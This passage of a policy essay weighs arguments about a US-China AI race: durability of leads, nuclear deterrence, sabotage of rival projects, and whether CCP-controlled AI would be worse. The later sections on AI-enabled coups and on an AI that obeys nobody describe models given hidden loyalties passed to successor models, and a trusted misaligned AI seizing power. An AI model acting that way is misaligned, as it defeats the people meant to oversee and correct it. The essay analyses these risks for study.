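Aschenbrenner lists several things that could slow the loop. He thinks the most important is limited computing power for experiments, because a million times more researchers would still have to share the same chips. He bases his tenfold speed-up on the expectation that the automated researchers would use those chips at least ten times more effectively. The best counterargument he has heard is from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories if extra research effort matters so much. The academics may contribute little because they lack chips, but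 a laboratory with 100 million automated researchers might soon run short of chips too.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), two American law professors add that diminishing returns are normal in technology. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to set the final limits. They argue that competitors will soon catch up once their own systems begin improving themselves, unless self-improvement brings exponential growth. In the last column of the table, the leader's advantage does shrink, as they predict, but slowly, from 2.7 to 1.9 after eighteen months. To close the gap quickly, a follower also has to learn from the leader.

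Recent history also counts against Brose's claim. Chinese laboratories have been behind American ones for years, and by his reasoning they should be falling further back, yet Anthropic describes them as "not far behind" on model intelligence. Brose could answer that AI has only begun to improve itself and that the gap will widen later. In that case, we can learn little from the present contest about whether either country could recover a lost lead. In KatjaGrace's reading group, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such rapid change.

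### Knowledge leaks, but factories don't move

Arbel and Tokson argue that a race needs a finish line and that AI has none, since each side goes on accumulating capabilities. They also argue that a leader who speeds up often helps its competitors speed up too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had built the model, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. Anthropic has also reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own models on the answers, a technique called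 distillation.

Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. In *Situational Awareness* he predicts that China will steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, unless American laboratories become far more secure. A Chinese project could then start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took less care, overtake the Americans. He disagrees with Arbel and Tokson about whether anyone can stop the leaks. Their examples come from a period when companies published their methods or sold access to their best models. If a laboratory kept its best system for internal research, outsiders would have no outputs to copy and perhaps no proof that the method worked, although spies could still get in.

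Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on advanced chips. They attribute these leads to huge capital investment, industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how that nobody can download. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers and through researchers who carry the knowledge with them.

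But if leads in lithography last, they could make a lead in AI more durable, because advanced AI needs the chips that lithography makes. Anthropic credits innovation and American export controls for the democracies' large lead in computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that governments can track. They also cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to build a model and its benchmark performance. Chips will matter even more if experiments become the bottleneck in automated research.

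So far, though, the lead in chips has not produced an equally large lead in models. Aschenbrenner himself did not expect chips to hold China back. He thought its factories could make good enough AI chips with older equipment, and that electricity would be the tighter limit on the largest projects. China, he wrote, had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the whole United States possessed. (Arbel and Tokson say it added more than that in 2024 alone, which is hard to reconcile with his figure and looks like a slip.)

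The reply about chips gives a reason to think that an American lead could last, but less reason to think a Chinese lead would. To keep a lead, China would have to overtake its rivals in chips, the input where it is weakest, or find a way to need fewer of them. Even a lasting lead does not necessarily bring domination. The Netherlands is home to the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but this has not made it a dominant power.

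### Turning research into weapons

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how a lead in technology can become military superiority. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in. The American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, guided weapons and stealth, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was.

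Aschenbrenner's figures are consistent for a lead of two or three years. At ten times the normal pace, such a lead equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the Gulf War gap. A six-month lead would equal only five years. He also claims that mere months might be enough, because early superintelligences might hack and shut down an opponent's forces, or direct small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, before the new technology had spread through the leading country's own army. That is possible, but the Gulf War is no evidence for it. Nor did the war give the coalition control of Iraq. The coalition destroyed much of the Iraqi army and freed Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein remained in power.

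The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) argues that an American lead of a few months is effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces need years to adopt AI. Broderick McDonald and Mathew Burrows argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the ability to deploy AI at scale matters far more than having the most advanced AI. Bauschard gives the example of drones, which somebody has to design, build from mined materials, power, maintain and carry to the battlefield.

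Brose supplies some of the best evidence for this objection. Military Times' *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (2026) reports his account of Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. He said that American forces fired eight to ten years' production of Tomahawk missiles in a few weeks, and that Iran was "still in the fight" because it had cheap drones and other low-cost weapons. He wants factories that can raise output tenfold or twentyfold with workers who need little training. This suggests that a country with better software could still run out of missiles. It also means that catching up in production is harder than his contrast with the Cold War implies.

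Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do the building. He thinks fully automated industry could push economic growth to tens of percent a year, and that the leader's economy would dwarf the others within a decade at most. If he is right, industrial capacity would eventually become one of the leader's strengths. But a rival that could see the new factories going up would have years to copy them, form alliances or attack.

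Some writers use the Spanish conquest of the Americas instead. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. When a member of KatjaGrace's reading group used the same example, others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, answered that an AI could find allies too, by advising one human faction against another. Including the allies improves the analogy, since it then describes a leader who wins by exploiting existing quarrels, but it still doesn't account for nuclear weapons, which nobody had during the conquest.

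### The nuclear obstacle

Goldstein and Salib write that nuclear deterrence worked between the superpowers because whichever side attacked could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. A decisive strategic advantage has to remove that threat. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish "subnuclear dominance", with which a state could subdue many adversaries while deterrence remained intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave every rival at its mercy.

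Proposals for breaking deterrence mostly involve finding nuclear weapons or stopping them in flight. Better sensors might make the ocean "transparent", exposing submarines, and might locate mobile missile launchers on land. Aschenbrenner imagines swarms of mouse-sized drones that cross borders undetected and disable nuclear forces, and automated factories that build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

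Most people who have studied how to undermine mutual assured destruction think it would be very hard. Even *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), which takes such superweapons seriously, calls this "a high bar". Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems, like many American and Russian ones, are not connected to networks that a hacker could reach. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that attempts to disable every weapon mechanically would probably leave some working, potentially dozens of warheads. Missile defence would also take time to build. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, is three years. A rival could spend those years adding warheads or sabotaging the shield. It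 could also get around the shield by sending weapons by torpedo or bomber, or by smuggling them in beforehand.

Even if an attacker destroyed 95% of a rival's 600 warheads and its defences stopped 90% of the rest, three would still get through. The attacker would also have to be confident of the result in advance, without ever having tried such an attack. To dominate the world completely, it would have to do this to every other nuclear-armed state, which for China includes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India.

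Nobody can rule out that a later superintelligence would find a method no one has thought of, and Hendrycks and colleagues include such "unknown unknowns" in their list. But that possibility is not evidence that the method exists, and this is probably the weakest step in getting from a lead to world control. Subnuclear dominance requires much less. The AI-driven drones that Amodei describes might let China conquer a democracy that has no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf. The result would be a terrible war and perhaps a lasting occupation, but several independent nuclear powers would remain.

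### Sabotage by the side that is behind

Rivals could act before finding out whether their deterrents still work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which sees another making a bid for AI dominance will disable the project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Rivals have reason to stop the project because its owner could either use it to dictate terms to everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

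A state can sabotage a rival's AI project covertly or attack it openly. Spies can find out what a laboratory is doing, and insiders or hackers can then corrupt its data or degrade a training run. Because training is unpredictable, the laboratory may not realise that anyone interfered. The next step is open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, followed by missile strikes on data centres. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and the project would still be exposed to insiders and hackers. They conclude that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would not stay secret or be safe.

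Their own historical examples are less encouraging. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States that see a threat coming do not always attack it, partly because the target may hit back. Timing an attack is also difficult. In the table's accelerating case, the leader's advantage grows from 5.7 at month 12, when it might not seem worth a war, to 74 at month 18, when the leader may be able to defend its data centres. Sabotage also usually delays a project without ending it.

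If MAIM does work, it protects the United States as well as China. An America that had fallen behind could sabotage a Chinese project, so losing the lead would not be the end that Brose describes. It would also make a very large lead dangerous to hold, because it invites attack. (How fear on each side feeds the other is the subject of a later section.)

### The decision to use it

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. One member of KatjaGrace's reading group thought it might have been able to dominate the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons and quickly building more. Another was sceptical because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities might only have driven Stalin to take the rest of Europe. A third pointed out that even a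 50% chance of global supremacy would not tempt most governments if it came with a 50% chance of their own destruction.

The American nuclear monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the United States never found out whether its lead had been decisive. A government with a decisive lead in AI might show the same restraint, or it might decide that the risks of using its lead had become small enough to accept. Aschenbrenner thinks almost anyone would find the temptation hard to resist.

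Arbel and Tokson argue that a country can win a military race for good in only three ways. It can conquer its competitor, destroy the competitor's ability ever to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submits. They write that American officials who mean any of these by "winning" should tell the public. Aschenbrenner proposes what he regards as a much milder course, in which the United States uses its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as it did when it built the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. But a country that can permanently forbid its rivals to build superintelligence, while keeping its own, already has most of what a decisive strategic advantage would give it.

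## Whether a future shaped by the CCP would be worse

Premise A3 of the domination argument is that if a government gains that kind of advantage and its AI does what it is told, the result would be far worse if the government were China's than if it were America's. Tomás B. asked for a defence of A3 in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* He granted, for the sake of argument, that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it. As a citizen of neither country, he wanted to know what life would be like for someone like him under each. He added that the CCP looks better if the intelligence of the people in charge matters.

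He got dozens of replies. One commenter observed that people who call a Chinese AGI worse seldom say who it would be worse for. If the CCP ends up running the world, a voter in Ohio stands to lose her vote, but a farmer in Kenya can't vote in American elections anyway. Another thought people focus too much on which side is safer and not enough on how much safer it is. A real difference might still be too small to warrant much of what governments use it to justify.

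### What the party has done with its power

From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing says the camps were training centres that it opened to prevent terrorism and has since closed. Some people replying to Tomás B. quarrelled over the word "genocide", but the party's willingness to lock up so many people largely because of their religion and ethnicity is enough to support A3 whether or not that word applies.

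Hong Kong may be a better guide for people who do not yet live under the party. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, Beijing promised that the city would keep its way of life for fifty years after the handover in 1997. In 2020, after months of protest, it imposed a national security law, and the next year it cut the share of legislators whom voters directly choose from half to 20 of 90. The guarantee had lasted 23 years, in a rich city with a free press and independent courts. One commenter thought the reunification had gone better than the 2019 protests suggested it would, because there had been no mass upheaval. But people in Hong Kong go to prison for organising opposition, so it's hard to tell whether they are content or cautious. Beijing has also always regarded Hong Kong as Chinese territory, so its conduct there is weaker evidence about what it would do in a foreign country such as Brazil.

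Both cases involve a government that feared losing control. An optimist could argue that a regime with an unbeatable robot army would have no need to jail people for jokes or blog posts. It could let them talk, and send small drones to disable the few who took up arms. Daily life might then be freer than it is in China now. Caplan's account of Stalin and Mao suggests otherwise, because security did not make either of them gentle. The freedom to criticise a government is also worth much less when nobody can change that government.

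### Replacing a bad leader

The way the two countries replace their leaders gives A3 better support. Americans can vote a president out after four years and cannot elect the same person more than twice. China's constitution also limited presidents to two terms until March 2018, when the National People's Congress abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to 2.

One reply to Tomás B.'s post suggested that American politics might change direction several times between the arrival of AGI and the moment when anything becomes permanent. If automation took away most people's jobs, voters could turn the United States into a country with a generous basic income that was capitalist in name only, much as China after Mao adopted markets but kept the socialist vocabulary. Chinese citizens would have far fewer chances to force such a change.

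Another commenter objected that China is not an arbitrary tyranny, because the party claims to represent the masses, and they push it back on course if a leader becomes unpopular enough. Events in late 2022 partly support this. The government dropped most of its "zero-Covid" controls within weeks of street protests in several cities, although the virus was also getting beyond its control. But the party gives way because it fears unrest, and obedient drones and automated surveillance would remove much of that fear. Elections can work without such fear, as long as the loser hands over command of the drones and surveillance systems.

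The argument from elections also depends on timing. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, as Amodei asks readers to imagine, it will come before Americans next elect a president, in November 2028. Several commenters who preferred American institutions to Chinese ones were gloomy because they distrusted the administration in office and did not expect it to be replaced in time.

### A pleasant future that falls short

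People who hope for an American lead sometimes concede that average welfare under the CCP might be fairly high. A government that controlled an economy a hundred times the size of today's world economy could pay everyone now alive the current average income with 1% of its output. Providing material comfort would then require very little generosity from either Beijing or Washington. If an AI could handle information as well as a market does, it might also spare a planned economy from blunders like the Great Leap Forward.

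Nor is China a miserable country today, on average. The World Happiness Report puts the way its people rate their own lives at 5.9 out of 10, just below South Korea's 6.0, and ranks it 68th of 147 countries. (People may answer cautiously if they think officials are listening, and pollsters don't visit detention camps.)

A utilitarian, who judges outcomes by total welfare, could go further and argue that the persecution of minorities would hardly affect the total in a future with trillions of people, since very few of them would belong to a persecuted group. This is a poor defence because, if the groups are small as a result of forced assimilation, it implies that the persecution matters less the more completely the state assimilates them. People who value rights or democracy for their own sake will reject the argument anyway, and will think a future shaped by the CCP worse than the utilitarian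 does.

The more serious loss might be moral change. If American leaders had been able to lock in their country's values in 1925, racial segregation would still be law in much of the United States. Americans ended it because its opponents could organise, publish and go to court, often at great personal risk. Anyone who locks in today's values, in either country, will also lock in mistakes that hardly anyone has noticed yet, perhaps about animals or about AI systems that turn out to be conscious. The complaint against the CCP is that it would leave fewer people free to point out these mistakes. If the best possible future is vastly better than a merely comfortable one, losing the chance to correct them could be the largest loss, though surveys of average happiness would not measure it.

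Comparing Western ideals with Chinese practice can exaggerate the contrast. The Mohists, Chinese philosophers, were judging actions by their benefit to everyone more than two thousand years before the English utilitarians. Buddhists have long taken the suffering of animals seriously, while the United States has factory farms. One reply to Tomás B. cited a 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who used surveys from 87 countries to compare support for values such as personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression. Japan scored higher than the United States and Britain, and the difference between Asia and the West became statistically insignificant once Welzel accounted for education and access to information. Taiwan's democracy also suggests that Chinese culture is compatible with these values. If moral change would be slower under the CCP, the likely cause is the party's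 monopoly on power, and a different Chinese government might not have the same effect.

### Redistribution, wars and changes of mind

Some participants argued the reverse of A3. One expected the CCP to share the wealth from AI more evenly, because the very rich had taken most of the gains from fifty years of American productivity growth. This participant rated fair distribution at least a hundred times more important than free speech. Another, who had written the long reply about elections, thought the record was more mixed. Xi has campaigned against corruption and for "common prosperity", and he seems to believe in parts of the socialist programme. But he also opposes what he calls "welfarism", and in slumps he has preferred to spend state money on strategic industries rather than on helping consumers buy things.

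Governments look after workers partly because they need their labour and their taxes. Once AI does the work, people without a vote have to rely on their rulers' goodwill. A party that still takes equality seriously might show goodwill that an entrenched American oligarchy would not. Redistribution is therefore a fair reason to be less sure of A3, though it is far from showing the reverse.

China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The United States has since fought in Iraq twice, in Afghanistan for twenty years and, in 2026, against Iran. People who live far from both countries have therefore had more reason to fear an American attack than a Chinese one. The usual reply, correctly, is that China was weaker for most of this period and may have held back only because it lacked the means, so its past conduct is little evidence of what its government would do with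 overwhelming power.

The United States at least has a longer record with overwhelming power than China under the CCP. After 1945 it occupied Japan and western Germany and left both as democracies, and it did not use its nuclear monopoly to rule the world. It also helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. This record looks better than conquest, but it offers little reassurance to countries whose voters choose a government the United States opposes.

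Chinese leaders' values have also changed enough to make long-term forecasts unreliable. Someone who projected Mao's values forward from the start of the Cultural Revolution in 1966 would not have predicted Deng's market reforms a dozen years later. Xi has since tightened control again. But the biggest of these changes came with a new leader, so China's past capacity for change would no longer be a reason for optimism if a ruler used AI to lock in his own values. This history therefore supports optimism most if lock-in comes late or never, whereas people who worry about A3 mostly expect it soon.

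### Amodei's list of possible abusers

Amodei does not assume that only dictators would misuse AI. In his January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", he lists the groups that worry him in order of severity:

1. the CCP;
2. democracies that are competitive in AI;
3. other non-democratic countries with large data centres;
4. AI companies.

Amodei ranks the actors that might use AI to impose totalitarian rule by their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. He puts the CCP first because it combines an advanced AI industry with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, which he thinks gives it the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me".

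Amodei ranks democracies second because AI needs so few people to operate it that a government could get round the usual safeguards against turning an army or intelligence service on the public. He fears there would be too few "fingers on the button". He would still arm democracies with AI but, according to the technology news site The Decoder, only if they don't use it in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, but he finds autonomous weapons a harder case because they also help countries such as Ukraine defend themselves.

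Amodei's list ranks dangers, but A3 depends on a comparison of outcomes. Even if he is right that the CCP is the most likely abuser, it doesn't follow that an American president who seized power with AI would rule any better than Xi. Amodei puts companies at the bottom because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what they would have to do to seize power is illegal. That placement is debatable, since companies train the models and people inside them would have the first opportunity to decide whom those models secretly obey. Amodei admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to raise the subject. Some critics accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to limit competition, and others, according to The Decoder, point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Neither complaint refutes the list, but the contract is a reason to be careful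 about his remedy, because a company that sells AI to the American military gains when democracies arm themselves with it.

### Power grabs inside a democracy

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could take over a country, including an established democracy. They worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal might otherwise stop a coup. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally. A company executive could give a model a hidden loyalty, which it would pass on to later models it helped train, including some the army might buy. Or a few people could keep a far more capable system to themselves and use it to plan and carry out the takeover.

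A commenter under Tomás B.'s post thought a plot inside an AI company was very unlikely, because it would need a whole team of skilled researchers willing to commit a serious crime, trust one another not to cut anyone out at the end, and keep the secret from every government. Another commenter replied that the researchers could themselves be AI systems, ordered to make their successors loyal to the chief executive. The first commenter's objection is a good one at a laboratory where humans still do most of the research, but it becomes much weaker as AI takes over that work, which several laboratories are trying to achieve.

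For A3, this means that "the US government gets AGI" covers several quite different outcomes. One commenter pointed out that an American AGI might follow the current administration, the Constitution, the leaders of Google or OpenAI, or the general opinions of the English-language internet. Someone could strongly prefer the Constitution to the CCP and still be unsure about the other three.

### The farmer in Kenya

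The Kenyan farmer cannot vote in either country, so American elections help her only if American voters care about her. Some commenters thought they would, because the United States has citizens with roots in nearly every nation and a political tradition of universal rights. Others pointed out that recent US policy has been "America first". In 2025 the US government closed its main foreign aid agency, which had paid for a good deal of medical care in Africa.

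A free press can protect foreigners as well as citizens. In 2004 American journalists published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and the army put some of the soldiers on trial. The victims couldn't vote in American elections, but they still benefited a little from American freedoms. A Chinese reporter with similar photographs of Chinese soldiers would have great trouble publishing them in China.

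One commenter feared American ideals because they are universal, which is why others welcomed them. An AI that served only China might leave the farmer in peace as long as her country posed no threat, while an AI with American values might think it had a duty to correct how Kenya is run. If so, American control of AI would be more likely than Chinese control to become control of the whole world. *AI and nationalism*, the essay that distinguishes autocratic governments from aggressive ones, rejects the choice between the two countries and argues for international institutions to govern the technology.

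The farmer probably still has some reason to prefer the American outcome, because she benefits from American courts and newspapers even though they are not her own. But she gains much less from that outcome than the Ohio voter does, and she could sensibly prefer that neither side win. Others would share that preference, since Gallup has found that more people worldwide disapprove than approve of each country's leadership.

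### The president who ignores the courts

In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Richard Nixon to hand over tape recordings of his conversations. He complied, and about two weeks later he resigned. The Court had no troops to enforce its order, and even the US marshals, who enforce court orders, belong to the Department of Justice, which is part of the executive branch that Nixon headed. Nixon gave in because he could not count on Congress and his own officials to back him if he refused.

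Whom AI systems obey might matter as much as which country builds them. If a US president's officials and soldiers were mostly AI systems instructed to obey him, he could ignore a court order to stop using them against his opponents, and no official would resign and no general would refuse an order. Most of what made American control preferable to the CCP's would then be gone, although state governments and a few stubborn human officials might still obstruct him. If the systems were instead instructed to obey the law, and courts or Congress could check them, the court's order would still constrain him.

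The risk of such a president weakens A3, but it has to be large to overturn it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future under accountable American control is worth 100, one under the CCP 60 and one under an American dictator 40. If *p* is the chance that American control ends in dictatorship, the American option is better as long as

100(1 − *p*) + 40*p* > 60,

which holds whenever *p* is below two-thirds. At a 30% risk, American control is worth 82 on average, so its advantage over the CCP shrinks from 40 points to 22. If CCP rule is worth 80 instead of 60, the break-even risk falls to one-third, and at 30% the advantage is only 2 points. Someone can therefore believe in A3 and also believe that making dictatorship at home less likely would do more good than any change in which country leads.

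### An AI that obeys nobody

All of this assumes that someone controls the AI. If no one does, the political system of the country that built it may have almost no effect on its behaviour. One commenter thought the differences between human political systems would be almost negligible next to a superintelligence. Another expected roughly the same range of possible outcomes whoever started the process.

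Which country builds the AI could still matter in two ways. One country might be more likely than the other to lose control of it, which is a separate dispute. An AI that escapes control might also keep some of the values it absorbed in training. Even then, the developer's nationality might not predict those values well, since Chinese developers also train on a great deal of English text, and commenters noted that their models often give opinions that sound Western.

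A human power grab could also lead to this outcome. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust the AI, and can't easily have people keep it in check at the same time. If the AI were misaligned, it could then take power for itself. A dictator in either country who had cut every other human out of the chain of command would have removed the people best placed to warn him of this.

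### Conduct now and values after reflection

Nearly all the evidence in this debate concerns how the two governments behave today or have behaved within living memory. It is the right evidence for judging the first years after one of them gained control, when familiar people would be in charge and would have the same habits and enemies as now, but it is much less useful for judging the year 3000. Ord and some other philosophers hope that humanity will one day have a "long reflection", a safe period in which people work out what is worth doing before they do anything irreversible. A ruler's current policies matter less to such a reflection than whether he would listen to someone who told him he was wrong, and whether anyone outside his circle could take part.

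Nobody knows whether careful thought leads everyone to similar conclusions or whether the conclusions depend on the starting point. If they depend on the starting point, a small group of rulers could shape everything that follows with its own assumptions. Otherwise, it may not matter much who begins, so long as the thinking takes place. The party's record on open argument is discouraging, because each leader adds to its doctrine, most recently with Xi Jinping Thought, but ordinary citizens may not publicly dispute it. American pluralism is better suited to this kind of thinking, for as long as it survives.

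There is very little evidence beyond that. One person who replied to Tomás B. predicted that a Chinese lead would bring a wider range of outcomes, both wonderful and terrible, and others have argued the same about an American lead. Present conduct is fairly good evidence that CCP control would be worse for a generation or two. But the claim that humanity would lose most of its future under CCP control rests on guesses about how rulers would think after centuries of advice from machines that do not exist yet.

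## Government, party, companies and people

The evidence that a future shaped by China would be worse is about how the CCP has used its power. Many writers who rely on that evidence say "China", which also includes the engineers at DeepSeek, a schoolteacher in Chengdu and the detainees in Xinjiang. Critics call this conflation. It can be unfair to those people, and it can undermine an argument that uses evidence about one group to draw a conclusion about another.

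### What "China" can mean

Xi Jinping and the six other members of the Politburo Standing Committee make the most important decisions on national policy. Below them is the party-state, which includes the ministries, provincial governments, courts, police and armed forces. The party has about 100 million members, most of whom have no influence over AI policy. China's leading AI companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are mostly private firms that compete with one another for customers and staff. The country's 1.4 billion people cannot vote its leaders out. "The Chinese" often also includes people of Chinese descent who live elsewhere, many of whom have never held a Chinese passport. They include more than five million Americans and about three-quarters of Singapore's citizens.

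The domination argument depends on a claim about the leadership, because A2 is about what the people who command an obedient AI would do with it. The recklessness argument is mostly about engineers and the officials who supervise them. The futility argument could be about either leaders or companies, because leaders might order a slowdown that companies evade, or demand a speed that companies can't reach without more chips. None of these arguments depends on what ordinary citizens want.

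In an essay against AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance" (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). If "China" means Xi and his colleagues, this is the domination argument, and what happened in Xinjiang and Hong Kong is relevant to it. If it means Chinese companies, the claim could come true because Alibaba sold more cloud computing than Amazon, which would cost American investors a lot of money but wouldn't take away anybody's vote. If it means the Chinese people, it's hard to say what would make the claim true, since they could become the richest people on earth and still have no say in how their government used its army.

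In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, Amodei wrote that the question for the next two years was "whether China will also be able to get millions of chips". Companies would buy many of those chips, but he worries that the Chinese state could direct more talent and money to military uses than America would. A chip shortage also affects citizens, because a chip that could help design a weapon could also help a hospital read scans. Amodei says in a footnote that he does not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, but he doesn't explain how export controls could keep chips from the army without also keeping them from hospitals.

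OpenAI used a narrower term than "China" when it told the Trump administration that the right policies would help American AI prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". "CCP-built" is literally false of the best-known Chinese models, which companies built. It is partly true in a looser sense, because Chinese rules require developers to make their models uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot won't discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Still, "China" would have been more accurate, since OpenAI could sensibly have meant only a group of companies.

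The conflation critique makes three claims:

- A ruling party's aims are not evidence of a people's values.
- The people whom the word "China" names as the threat would be the regime's first victims.
- Suspicion of "China" falls on individuals who have done nothing wrong.

### Taiwan

In 1980 Taiwan and the mainland were both one-party dictatorships. The Kuomintang, which had lost the Chinese civil war to the CCP, had governed the island under martial law since 1949. It lifted martial law in 1987, Taiwanese voters first elected their president directly in 1996, and in 2000 the Kuomintang lost the presidency and handed it over peacefully. Most of the island's 23 million people descend from mainland settlers. The Kuomintang's rule in 1980 was therefore a poor guide to whether people of Chinese heritage wanted democracy.

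This is good evidence that such a heritage does not produce dictatorship by itself, but much weaker evidence of what people on the mainland want today. Taiwan spent fifty years as a Japanese colony and then depended on American protection, and its people have lived apart from the mainland for most of the time since 1895. Most of them now call themselves Taiwanese rather than Chinese. The CCP has controlled mainland schools and newspapers for more than 75 years, which is long enough to influence what people value. Researchers have to ask people on the mainland to find out whether it has done so.

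### What people say when no one can identify their answer

When asked directly in surveys, around 90% of Chinese citizens say they support the party, and Chinese officials like to quote the figure. But respondents who fear the government have an obvious reason to praise it.

A list experiment lets people give a sensitive answer without revealing it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees a list of harmless items and reports how many apply, but not which ones. The second does the same with a list that contains those items plus a sensitive one. Because the groups are random, any sizeable difference between their average counts should come from the extra item. If the first group averages 1.90 and the second 2.55, about 65% of people agree with the sensitive item.

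*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) used this method with 1,602 internet users in China between April and June 2018. It asked respondents how many they trusted from a list of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. For some respondents the list also included "the central government", and for others it included their local government. A separate list tested support for abolishing the presidential term limit, which had happened in March 2018. Two more online surveys, in June and November 2020, used lists to measure support for Xi and the political system. Each had about 2,000 respondents, balanced to resemble the census.

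| Respondents who | Survey date | Asked directly | By list |
|---|---|---|---|
| trust the central government | 2012–13 | 92% | 88% |
| trust the central government | 2018 | 90% | 77% |
| trust their local government | 2018 | 72% | 67% |
| support ending the presidential term limit | 2018 | 60% | 37% |
| support Xi's leadership | 2020 | 94% | 65–70% |
| believe the government works for the people | 2020 | 91% | about 65% |
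| think China's system of government is best | 2020 | 86% | just over 50% |

The results for 2012–13 come from a face-to-face survey by the political scientist Wenfang Tang. Nicholson and Huang also cite two online studies in which direct questions overstated support by 25 and 28 percentage points. The gap therefore ranges from 4 points to about 35, depending on the year, the question and how researchers reached people. Some respondents in face-to-face surveys count the items on their fingers, which reveals the answer the list is meant to hide. This may help explain why Tang found such a small gap.

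List experiments are also imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and counts that typically vary by about one item, the margin of error is roughly nine points either way. The 37% estimate for ending the term limit excludes people who gave a neutral answer when asked directly, and its margin of error includes 50%, so it doesn't prove that a majority was opposed. True support for the party may also be lower than the list estimates, because respondents who think the government is watching them online may not trust even an anonymous count.

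Fear is clearest in the answers about protest. In 2020, of the people who said they would not join an anti-government protest, only 8% said directly that they feared the consequences. Based on the lists, an estimated 40% of all respondents stayed away from protest out of fear. Ethnic minorities seem to hide their views the most. When asked directly, they were more likely than Han Chinese, the ethnic majority, to say they supported Xi, but their support as estimated from the lists was about 20 points lower than that of the Han.

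These figures are awkward for both sides. The CCP has more genuine support than a regime that merely holds its people hostage would have. College graduates were somewhat more supportive than people who had left school early, perhaps because of what universities teach or because graduates have done well under the system. But if only half of China's adults prefer its system of government, hundreds of millions do not. People can also support the party without sharing all its aims. A woman who trusts Beijing because it built a railway to her town may not want it to rule Brazil with AI.

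The critique's first claim therefore holds, but it does little to weaken the domination argument. If a few leaders will command the AI, other people's values matter only as far as the leaders must respect them. A large gap between the party's values and the public's might even strengthen the argument, because it would give the party more reason to use AI for repression. The gap does, however, count against the idea that a future Chinese government would have to resemble the current one.

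### The first victims

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei distinguishes the CCP from the Chinese people. He puts the CCP first in his list of threats, but says that the Chinese people are the "most likely to suffer" from its AI-enabled repression and have no voice in what their government does. He says he admires them and supports Chinese dissidents. He also thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. His wording slightly blurs the distinction between the party and Chinese companies, since the entry headed "The CCP" opens by ranking China's AI capabilities, which are mostly the work of companies.

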